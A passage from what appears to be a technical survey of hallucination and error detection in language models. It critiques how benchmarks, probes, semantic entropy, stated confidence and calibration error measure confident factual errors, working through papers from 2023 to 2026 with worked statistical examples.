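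*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) tests how models respond to a false premise. GPT-5.1 questions the tested model about a familiar concept, such as natural selection, first asking for the main idea, an example and a checkable detail. In the fourth turn, it attributes a thesis to an expert who doesn't exist, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance", and asks the model to evaluate it. It then follows up in a fifth turn. Nine models each discussed eight concepts with five different amounts of background text, for a total of 360 dialogues. Three judge models scored every reply for factual accuracy from 0 to 1, and the fourth-turn reply scored below 0.5 in 18% of dialogues.

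Baxi personally checked the invented items and searched for them on Google Scholar. However, the printed prompt has GPT-5.1 create an expert during the dialogue, and any name it made up then would not have been checked this way. Nobody compared the judge models with human markers either.

Baxi acknowledges that a cooperative model may discuss the thesis without believing the professor exists, but argues that the fifth turn helps distinguish the two because politeness alone wouldn't lead a model to add invented details. This is plausible but untested. An obvious test, which Baxi leaves to future work, would be to tell the model beforehand that accuracy comes first.

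Baxi's main result is a correlation of −0.817 between a model's accuracy on the trap and its overall robustness index, so models that answered the trap more accurately tended to have lower robustness. This doesn't support Baxi's conclusion that rejecting fabrications predicts robustness. The index's formula probably explains much of the negative correlation, since it divides by a sum that includes one of the accuracy scores. GPT-5 has 0.98 on that score and gets an index of 0.534 ("brittle"), while o4-mini has 0.83 and gets the top index of 0.914. The index is therefore a poor way to rank models, though the trap is a useful kind of question.

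### Mason and Anand's test

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, combine several kinds of unknowable question in one test. Their preprint from March 2026 opens with the claim that models report their highest confidence "precisely when they are fabricating". They describe five types of question, and their appendix lists invented citations as a further group:

| Type | Example | Questions |
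|---|---|---|
| Control | the capital of France | 80 |
| Wombat (true but implausible) | wombat droppings are cube-shaped | 20 |
| Glavinsky (plausible inventions) | a syndrome with a made-up name | 25 |
| Westphalia (obvious inventions) | a treaty that never existed | 25 |
| Private/Future | whether it will rain next Thursday | 25 |
| Invented citations | a reference to a non-existent paper | 25 |

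Four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families) each answered all 200 questions, for a total of 800 answers. Half of the questions have a known answer.

Mason and Anand asked the models to state their confidence and report AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means the signal is reversed. At 0.28, if you pair a random false answer with a random correct one, the false answer has the higher stated confidence 72% of the time, counting ties as half. The signal is still informative, because flipping it would give an AUROC of 0.72, but the user would have to know in advance to flip it.

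This result is hard to assess because the preprint has no table for it, no sample size and no account of how the models' replies were converted into scores. Mason and Anand write that confidence was highest on plausible inventions, moderate on knowable questions, and lower on private and future ones. If so, stated confidence wrongly ranks plausible inventions above knowable questions but correctly ranks private and future questions below them, so the overall AUROC depends on how many of each kind of unknowable question the test contains.

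The second detector, **token entropy**, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer. Its AUROC is 0.757 across the four models. According to the appendix, this figure measures how well the detector separates knowable questions from unknowable ones, regardless of what the models replied.

Many of those replies weren't fabrications. Mason and Anand count 75.8% of the raw answers as right, which leaves about 194 errors if the figure covers all 800. Even if all the errors were on the 400 unknowable questions, the models responded acceptably to at least 206 of them, presumably by declining. More than half of the answers that entropy is credited with flagging were therefore acceptable.

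Another of their experiments does test whether entropy finds errors, and it shows a modest benefit. They checked the 10% of answers that a detector rated riskiest and replaced any fabrications with an abstention. Accuracy rose to 81.7% with entropy and 79.2% with answer length. If checking corrects every wrong answer it covers, checking at random would give about 78.2% and a perfect detector would give 85.8%. On the same assumption, about 59% of the answers picked by entropy were wrong, compared with 24% of all answers.

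These accuracy figures depend on how the answers were marked. A program first looked for the expected answer, and Qwen3-4B, one of the tested models, classified the unclear cases. For plausible inventions, it was prompted to judge whether the response was factually correct, as it was for real facts. A small model therefore had to recognize on its own that the subject was invented, which loses much of the advantage of using invented subjects. Mason, one of the authors and the only human marker, then marked 80 random answers without seeing the automatic labels and agreed with 75 of them (94%). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

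**Low entropy during fabrication.** Mason and Anand's preprint is inconsistent about whether models have low or high entropy when they fabricate. The background section and one figure caption describe it as often low, but another figure shows an average entropy of about 0.13 for a known fact and high entropy for a plausible fabrication. They also call citations an "inversion" because invented ones have low entropy, which makes sense only if other fabrications have high entropy. Fabrications probably do usually have high entropy, because if low entropy were the rule, a detector that flags high entropy would have an AUROC below 0.5 rather than the reported 0.757.

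They also note that refusals have the same low entropy as confident correct answers. If at least 206 refusals were indistinguishable from answers to knowable questions, the AUROC could be at most about 0.74, even if every fabrication had higher entropy than all of those answers. The reported AUROC is slightly higher, so entropy may be partly detecting refusals.

The same questions tended to produce high entropy in all four models, with a correlation of 0.762. Mason and Anand present this as evidence that the signal generalizes and reflects properties of the question. But we would also expect this result from a detector that responds to the kind of question rather than to what a particular model knows. In a second set of models, which they accessed through an API, the correlation was only 0.36.

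### Recognizing the kind of question

No model can have learned facts about an invented person, so the label "unknown" depends only on the question. A detector could get a perfect score by recognizing odd names or questions about the future, without using any information about the model.

In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 6,363 questions without a definite answer, such as what Napoleon was eating when he decided to get married, and paired them with the most similar questions they could find in a Reddit dataset. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to tell the two groups apart with nearly 100% accuracy. GPT-4, prompted to do the same without examples, reached 71%. BERT had probably learned how questions from each source tend to look, since it surely didn't understand the limits of human knowledge better than GPT-4.

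The same problem affects the AUROC of 1.000 that Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report for a probe in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma-2-2B 50 questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onward, the probe separated the two groups perfectly using activations at the end of the question. But the size of the name's vector before the model had processed the question alone correctly classified 83% of cases, so much of the task may be recognizing unusual spellings. They also tested the probe on each question after training it on the other 99, so it had nearly always seen similar wording.

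Galeone and colleagues have a good reply to this objection. The output of a single attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model's activations distinguish more than real names from fake ones. But the head's output may reflect only how familiar the entity is. In a later test, the model correctly answered all 20 questions about obscure real things, such as the capital of Nauru. Galeone and colleagues don't say whether the 0.993 comes from the same questions. If it does, the head was separating two groups of facts that the model knew, and a detector built on it would flag correct answers.

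Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call this kind of signal "entity recognition". They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into simpler features, and found directions that indicate whether the model recognizes an athlete or a film as something it can recall facts about. These directions also causally affected whether the chat model refused to answer. This causal effect is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a probe can find a pattern the model never uses.

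The effect doesn't appear with every feature or method. Galeone and colleagues found that amplifying a feature that responds to unrecognized names, even by 50 times, didn't change refusals. Steering along the direction that separated real from fake names in the activations made the model fabricate more. But steering with a mixture of a different detection direction and a refusal direction raised refusals on 30 plausible inventions from 13% to 60%.

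A model can recognize an entity without knowing a particular fact about it. It will recognize Barack Obama in a question about his third-grade teacher, but it may well not know the teacher's name. If it makes one up, a detector that looks for unfamiliar names in questions would miss the fabrication.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much of a detector's performance comes from the question, using a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect. It finds strong question-side signals in many existing benchmarks. When it controls for these signals, the part of performance that reflects a model's awareness of its own knowledge is substantially smaller than earlier work had reported.

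### Cues in the answers

Tests that use prepared answers can contain a similar shortcut. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, pairs correct answers written by people with false ones written by a language model. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on features of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, and another on word choice. The classifiers identified the false answers in MedHallu with 80.4% and 88.1% accuracy, respectively, without checking any facts.

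To remove this cue, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers and then make a small factual change to each, such as replacing "with head injuries" with "without head injuries". On the resulting 646 pairs, the two classifiers' accuracy fell to 41.7% and 31.0%. Scores this far below 50% may come from how the data was split. If one answer of a near-identical pair is in the training data and the other in the test data, a classifier tends to give the second the label of the first, which is always wrong. Kwok and colleagues don't mention keeping pairs together. Even so, the results show that the strong style cue is gone.

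Detectors did poorly on the new pairs as measured by macro F1, which averages performance over true and false answers and is around 50 for guessing. A probe scored 36.8, and a fine-tuned classifier scored 33.3 because it gave every answer the same label. The best detector that wasn't given a supporting passage was GPT-4o, which scored 60.2 after seeing a few solved examples.

The missing style cue only partly explains these low scores. Kwok and colleagues also made the benchmark harder by keeping only the false answers that had fooled a judge model. GPT-4o, again without a passage, scored only 64.3 on MedHallu, where the style cue was still present. The cue therefore seems to matter mainly for detectors trained on labeled answers, which can learn to exploit it. *MEDFABRIC* also provides little evidence about whether a detector can find unknown facts, because the tested models didn't write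 the answers to show what they knew.

### Controls

The most direct control is to replace invented names with obscure real ones of similar length, spelling and origin. Researchers can then use repeated sampling to check which facts the model knows. A detector trained on invented people should give higher scores to the unknown facts than to the known ones, even though all the names are real and look alike. Jung and Gonen report that their non-existent terms can serve as a proxy for rare real concepts, so invented names are a reasonable source of training data, but the final test should use real ones.

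*Refusing the Impossible* includes 91 control tasks, each made by minimally changing an impossible request, for example by replacing a non-existent package with a real one that does the same job. These show whether a detector has learned to flag the style of the request. They don't control for the familiarity of the package name, which may be much higher for the real package.

Researchers can check whether a probe depends on wording by testing it on new question templates. For example, they can train it on "What is the capital of…?" and test it on "Which city is the seat of government in…?" or on questions about treaties and scientists. Holding out individual names isn't enough if the rest of the question stays the same.

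A classifier trained on the question text alone is also a useful baseline, with its AUROC reported next to the detector's. If the classifier gets 0.95 and a probe gets 0.97, the probe may be using mostly the same cues. The classifier's high score doesn't prove this, because unfamiliar names really are associated with unknown facts, but the test can't rule it out. The probe's result would be more informative on pairs of questions that the classifier can't tell apart.

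Events after training allow a control that invented people don't. An event from 2025 is unknown to a model whose training ended in 2024, but its successor may have learned about it. If each comparison uses the same question for both models, a classifier given only the question produces identical scores and gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A detector that does better must be using something about the model. However, the older model is always the one that lacks the fact, so a detector would also do well if it gave that model higher scores on every question. Including obscure facts that only the older model has learned would expose this.

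## Errors the model makes with confidence

Most evaluations put all false answers into one class. The AUROC then weights each kind of error by how common it is, so a detector that catches the common kind can score well while missing a rarer kind completely. The errors it misses are often answers like "Chicago" for Obama, so researchers have to separate these from guesses like "Portland" for Johnston before computing scores.

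Identifying confident errors requires a definition of confidence, and there are several. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats hallucinations as confident errors, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. This definition concerns wording, but confidence can also mean that the model states a high percentage, assigns the answer a high probability or gives the same answer repeatedly.

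Two papers from 2025 classify errors by the model's behavior. Tan and colleagues classify them by whether the model repeats the error, and Cheang and colleagues by how much the answer depends on the subject of the question. Neither method tests whether the model knows the right answer, so both can group confident errors made despite that knowledge, which HACK isolates, with confident errors about facts the model never learned.

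### Errors that the model repeats every time

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the model makes it in every sample. They record the model's greedy answer, have a judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, mark it, and drop refusals. For each false answer, they draw 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and use an entailment model to check whether all 16 mean the same thing. If any answer differs in meaning, they call the error inconsistent.

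The low temperature makes it easier for all 15 samples to agree. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the wrong answer, "Chicago", a probability of 0.8 and the right answer, "Honolulu", 0.2. All 15 samples would be "Chicago" only 3.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Chicago" rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples are "Chicago" 40% of the time. Some self-consistent errors therefore occur on questions where the model gives the right answer a fair amount of probability.

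Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 60 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 100 and 60, the self-consistent share rises from 17% to 38%.

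This trend may have causes besides stubborn misconceptions. Larger models may concentrate more probability on one answer, in which case the same 15-sample rule would class more of their errors as self-consistent. Wrong reference answers could also contribute. If a model always gives the true answer but the dataset lists a false one, this counts as a self-consistent error, and a larger model will give the true answer more often.

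Even a few wrong reference answers could distort the evaluation. Suppose a model consistently gives the true answer to 700 questions, and 2% of those questions have a wrong reference answer. The model's 14 correct answers to them would be counted as self-consistent errors. If there are also 60 real self-consistent errors, 19% of the total is spurious, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.91. A manual review disagreed with the judge on one answer out of 300, but it would miss wrong reference answers unless the reviewers also checked the facts.

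To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, so the probes had equal amounts of training data. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
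|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The results followed the same pattern for the other three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral) and for the TriviaQA questions. Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors in every combination of model and dataset, and semantic entropy's performance always dropped the most.

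### Why semantic entropy had to fail

Semantic entropy is zero when all samples agree, and Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all samples agree. Suppose the detector used the same samples that defined the group. Every error would then score exactly 0. No correct answer can score below 0, so no error could rank above a correct answer, and the best possible outcome for any pair would be a tie. If $z$ is the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy, then

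$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{correct}}) = 0 + \frac{z}{2}.$$

The result depends only on the correct answers and can't exceed 0.5, whatever the model or the questions. A score of 0.46 would mean that the model's samples agreed on 92% of the questions it got right. By this formula, the Mistral model's score of 0.36 on SciQ would mean only that its correct answers varied more, with 73% of them unanimous, and not that it failed worse.

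The definition also raises the score on inconsistent errors. If all of these errors have entropy above zero, each ranks above every correct answer with zero entropy, so the AUROC is at least $z$. With $z$ at 0.92, the definition alone would give semantic entropy a score of at least 0.92 on this group and exactly 0.46 on the other group. The reported scores of 0.88 and 0.46 are close to these values.

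Two of the eight scores on self-consistent errors are slightly above the limit, at 0.52 and 0.54, probably because Tan and colleagues defined the groups with 15 samples and computed the entropy separately with 10. If a model gives the same false answer 98% of the time, all 15 samples will agree 74% of the time, so the error will usually count as self-consistent. But there is an 18% chance that at least one of 10 new samples will differ, which gives the error an entropy above zero.

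If $e$ is the share of errors that get a positive score on the new samples, the AUROC can be at most

$$\frac{1-e}{2} + e = \frac{1+e}{2}.$$

A score of 0.54 therefore requires at least about 8% of the errors to show some disagreement the second time. The choice of estimator could have the same effect, because the version from Kuhn and colleagues can give a single group a score above zero if the group's probability isn't rescaled to 1.

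The low score is not evidence that semantic entropy works worse than expected, because Farquhar and colleagues never claimed it would catch errors the model repeats. The useful finding is how many of the model's errors are repeated.

This objection doesn't apply to P(True) or the probes, because neither computes its score from agreement between samples. P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors across the four models and two datasets, which was 0.09 to 0.15 lower than on inconsistent errors. Probes tested on the dataset they were trained on scored between 0.75 and 0.86, a drop of 0.06 to 0.14. These drops are real, but the probe scores are still far enough above 0.5 to show that self-consistent errors can be detected to some extent from the model's internal states.

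Token probability is a partial exception. It doesn't use the samples, but a model is more likely to repeat a high-probability answer, so selecting repeated errors also selects probable ones. Repetition and token probability are only loosely related because an answer's probability may be divided among several phrasings.

A better control would compare self-consistent errors only with correct answers that the model also repeats every time. Agreement would then be the same in both groups, so any AUROC above 0.5 would come from other information. This would probably change the scores very little for models that nearly always repeat their correct answers.

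### What a second model adds

The combined probe described earlier, which adds a second model's activations to the first model's, raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test, by 0.015 to 0.10. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with training data from SciQ, and from 0.73 to 0.83 with training data from TriviaQA.

Tan and colleagues also tried different second models on the answers of Qwen2.5-7B:

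| Second model | Its activations alone | Combined with Qwen2.5-7B's |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The two 3-billion-parameter models did almost as well alone as Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the answers. This suggests that much of what the ordinary probe detects is general information about the question and answer, which another model can also extract from the text. If the probe mainly detected uncertainty specific to Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from another company shouldn't have come so close. The 70-billion-parameter models probably did better because they have learned more of the facts.

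The approach depends on how often models make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

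These percentages have different denominators. The 9.6% includes questions that the larger model answered correctly, while the 87% covers only models that were wrong. If Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 15% of Qwen's self-consistent errors, then 9.6% would mean that it made the same mistake as Qwen in nearly two thirds of the cases where it failed. Multiple-choice questions also have only a few wrong answers to choose from. A second model therefore helps mainly when it can answer correctly, and if neither model can, they are still likely to agree on a false answer.

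Another way to detect confident errors is to give the model new information. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on the harder MedXpertQA, 79% were. When the researchers asked again with retrieved evidence against the answer, 14% to 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the correct ones. Without evidence, an instruction to argue the opposite side changed none of 746 answers. Using an answer's tendency to change as a detector of errors gave modest AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73, but disagreement among the original eight answers would score exactly 0.5 because they all agreed.

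### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues instead split errors by how the model arrives at them. Language models use attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "The name of the father of Barack Obama is", attention carries information about the subject, Barack Obama, to the last token, where the model predicts the answer. The researchers run each prompt normally, then again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked. If the predictions hardly change, the model wasn't using much information about the subject.

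They measure the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions, $P$ before blocking and $Q$ after it:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If there are only two possible answers and blocking reduces the first one's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.28. If blocking reduces the probability from 0.8 to 0.7, the divergence is only 0.007.

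The threshold is the average divergence for the model's correct answers. False answers above it are "associated hallucinations", and the rest are "unassociated hallucinations". Sorting the greedy answers to 12,293 prompts gave these counts:

| Answer | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. An evaluation that groups all false answers together would mostly measure how well detectors find the other 84–86%.

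Cheang and colleagues tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. They trained new probes for each test. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
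| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The pattern for Mistral was similar, but its exact values are less certain because they differ between two tables in the paper. For example, the subject probe's AUROC on unassociated errors is 0.81 in one table and 0.89 in the other.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the best probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. With the same cut-off, the version for associated errors caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%.

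Page views predict unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, although they contain no information about the model or its answer. This is because unassociated errors mostly concern obscure people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore rose from about 1% to 29% of all errors.

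If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, confident errors will be more common in everyday use than in a test full of obscure names. But even in the most popular group, unassociated errors outnumbered confident errors by more than two to one.

Checking agreement between samples gave a smaller gap between the two kinds of error. With five samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, agreement had an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones. The second score is poor, but it would have been near or below 0.5 if all the associated errors had been self-consistent. Many of them must therefore vary between samples, so the two papers' hard cases only partly overlap.

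### Teaching a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to decline the questions it gets wrong. They fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA-3-8B, each on 1,000 correct answers left unchanged and 1,000 errors replaced with refusals. One version used only unassociated errors and the other only associated errors. They then tested both on new questions.

| Errors in the training data | Refused: unassociated | Refused: associated | Refused: previously correct |
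|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | not stated in the text |

The first version refused associated errors about as often as questions it used to answer correctly, so it had apparently not learned to tell the two apart. Training directly on associated errors barely helped. In reaching 82%, the model also stopped answering nearly three in ten of the questions it had got right.

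If the same refusal rates applied to the full set of questions, we estimate that the first version would still give about 2,470 correct answers, 1,330 unassociated errors and 1,010 associated errors. Its accuracy on the questions it answers would rise from 29% to 51%. But associated errors would rise from 16% to 43% of all errors, so the mix of errors would be much harder to detect after this training than before it.

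### Whether the attention split is circular

Cheang and colleagues split the errors by how strongly blocking attention changes the output, and one of the detectors uses attention to the subject. Some of the difference between the groups therefore results from the labelling, as it did for semantic entropy. They acknowledge that strong attention effects are expected for associated errors under this labelling.

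The effect is weaker here because the threshold is in the middle of the correct answers' range instead of at its edge. Suppose half of the correct answers are above the threshold and a detector treats a small divergence as a warning. Every unassociated error would get a stronger warning than the correct answers above the threshold. If the ranking against the other correct answers were random, the AUROC would be $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Every associated error would get a weaker warning than the correct answers below the threshold, so with random ranking against the rest, the AUROC would be $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The selection would produce this gap of 0.5 even if the divergence had no other connection with truth.

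This objection applies most strongly to the probability of the answer. Blocking attention can change a distribution a lot when most of the probability is on one answer, so selecting errors with a large change tends to select errors to which the model gave high probability. An AUROC near 0.5 is therefore unsurprising. The connection with page views is less direct and comes from models tending to learn more about popular people.

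The selection is largely not a problem for the trained probes. A probe trained on associated errors could learn to treat a *large* change as a sign of error, because all the errors are above the threshold and only some correct answers are. In the example above, this would give it an AUROC of 0.75. The selection therefore gives these probes a useful cue, if the activations they read contain it, and can't explain why they scored only 0.58 to 0.69.

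As another check, Cheang and colleagues corrupted the activations of the subject or the last token instead of blocking attention. Both interventions strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less. They call this independent validation, but corrupting the subject's activations removes much of the same information as blocking attention to it. The refusal results are better evidence because they measure what the model does on new questions.

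The comparison would be cleaner if it applied the same threshold to errors and correct answers. It would then compare associated errors with correct answers above the threshold, and unassociated errors with correct answers below it. That way, a detector's score couldn't rise or fall just because one group depends more on the subject.

### Confident errors in current models

Both papers used open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters in the detector tests. Figures from 2026 show that much newer models still make confident errors, but the rate depends heavily on the task and on how "confident" is defined.

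In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on agentic question answering, in which a model takes several steps to find an answer. When the relevant evidence was buried, 120 of the 167 wrong answers that had a rating (72%) were rated 80 or higher, and only 15 were rated below 50. These errors may come from misreading or missing evidence, so they provide little evidence about recall from memory.

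The figures are far lower in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), where models had to name the author of a text. The share of all answers that named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80% was 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Argon was right only 14.8% of the time, so about 4% of its wrong answers were confident, compared with 72% in the other study. The models rarely claimed to be sure, perhaps because guessing an author is obviously uncertain.

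The closest thing to a factual recall figure comes from the benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which defines a hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{partly right answers} + \text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right. A model with 68% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50% would answer 16% of all questions wrongly. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, so a very small model can do well on this measure, presumably by declining most questions. The rate doesn't show whether a model would repeat its wrong answers or how sure it was of them.

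*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses a design closer to that of Tan and colleagues. Students in a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller check with 10 samples on each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same level of agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The models' overall accuracy implies that about 70–75% of each model's errors were on questions with this level of agreement.

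That share is high partly because of the format. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, so some of the agreement reflects a preference for a position in the list. The answer key also seemed to be wrong for a few questions. Both models now have successors, and there is only a tiny sample for one of them. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) lists a model called Astra, presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which gave the same label every time on 28 of 30 legal items and was wrong on six of those 28.

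Current frontier models also usually reason at length before answering, which the models in the two 2025 papers did not. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this by switching reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. He measured the chance that two wrong answers to a question are identical:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)},$$

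where $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ the number that give the wrong answer $a$. Four samples of "Chicago" and one of "Boston" would give $(4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$.

Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. It also made the models much more accurate. The share of questions that the models got wrong in most samples fell from 37% to 14% on average. So reasoning left fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to detect through disagreement. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer without reasoning but an error with it. The questions were mathematics and multiple choice, so Althoubi doesn't show that the same happens with facts such as birthplaces.

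Some evidence suggests that closed models also make errors by association. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fitted two candidates, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to choose Einstein. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to give only a name. Many errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. These errors resemble "Chicago" for Obama, but Hu and colleagues inferred the association from answers to questions designed to provoke it.

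None of these studies repeats the main detector comparisons on a current frontier model. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 questions with GPT-4.1-mini. All three correlated weakly with correctness (0.31, 0.21 and 0.19), with wide error margins, but he didn't score them separately on repeated errors. We therefore don't know whether P(True)'s performance would drop as much on a frontier model's repeated errors as it did on Llama-3.1-8B's.

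Cheang and colleagues note that outside researchers can't apply the attention split to closed models. Researchers could still apply it to large open-weight ones. Tan and colleagues' split needs only text, so anyone who can draw 15 answers per question from a closed model could count its self-consistent errors and test a prompted second model on them.

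## Comparing detectors when the model is overconfident

An overconfident model may overstate its confidence in every answer, or it may be more confident in some false answers than in correct ones. Rescaling the confidence scores can correct a general overstatement, but it doesn't change the order in which they rank the answers. A comparison of detectors therefore has to measure whether the scores are too high separately from whether they rank correct answers above false ones.

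### Inflated confidence and bad ranking

Suppose a model gives two correct answers with confidence 0.99 and 0.97, and two false ones with confidence 0.95 and 0.93. A detector that ranks answers by confidence places both false answers below both correct ones, so its AUROC is 1.0. But the model is still overconfident by 46 percentage points, because its average confidence is 0.96 and only half of its answers are correct.

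If we swap the figures so that the false answers have confidences of 0.99 and 0.97, the average confidence, accuracy and overconfidence stay the same, but the AUROC falls to 0. So we can't tell from the 46-point overconfidence whether the model's confidence can be used to detect its errors.

In the original example, someone who flags answers with confidence below 0.5 would flag nothing and might conclude that the detector is useless. A cut-off of 0.96 would flag both false answers and neither of the correct ones. A researcher couldn't guess that cut-off in advance but could fit it on held-out answers from the same model. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models that also process images. The researchers pooled up to 60 samples from each benchmark, chose the cut-off for each model and method that classified the most samples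 correctly, and used that same cut-off on every benchmark.

Choosing the cut-off by overall accuracy works less well when errors are rare. If 5% of answers are false, a detector that flags nothing is right about 95% of them. A detector that catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones is right about only 89.5%, though most users would prefer it.

### Calibration error

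The usual measure of inflated confidence is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. With bins 0.1 wide, the four answers above all fall into the top bin, and the error is 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46. With two bins of two answers each, the gaps are 0.02 and 0.94, and the error is 0.48. So results from different binning rules are not quite comparable, even for the same answers.

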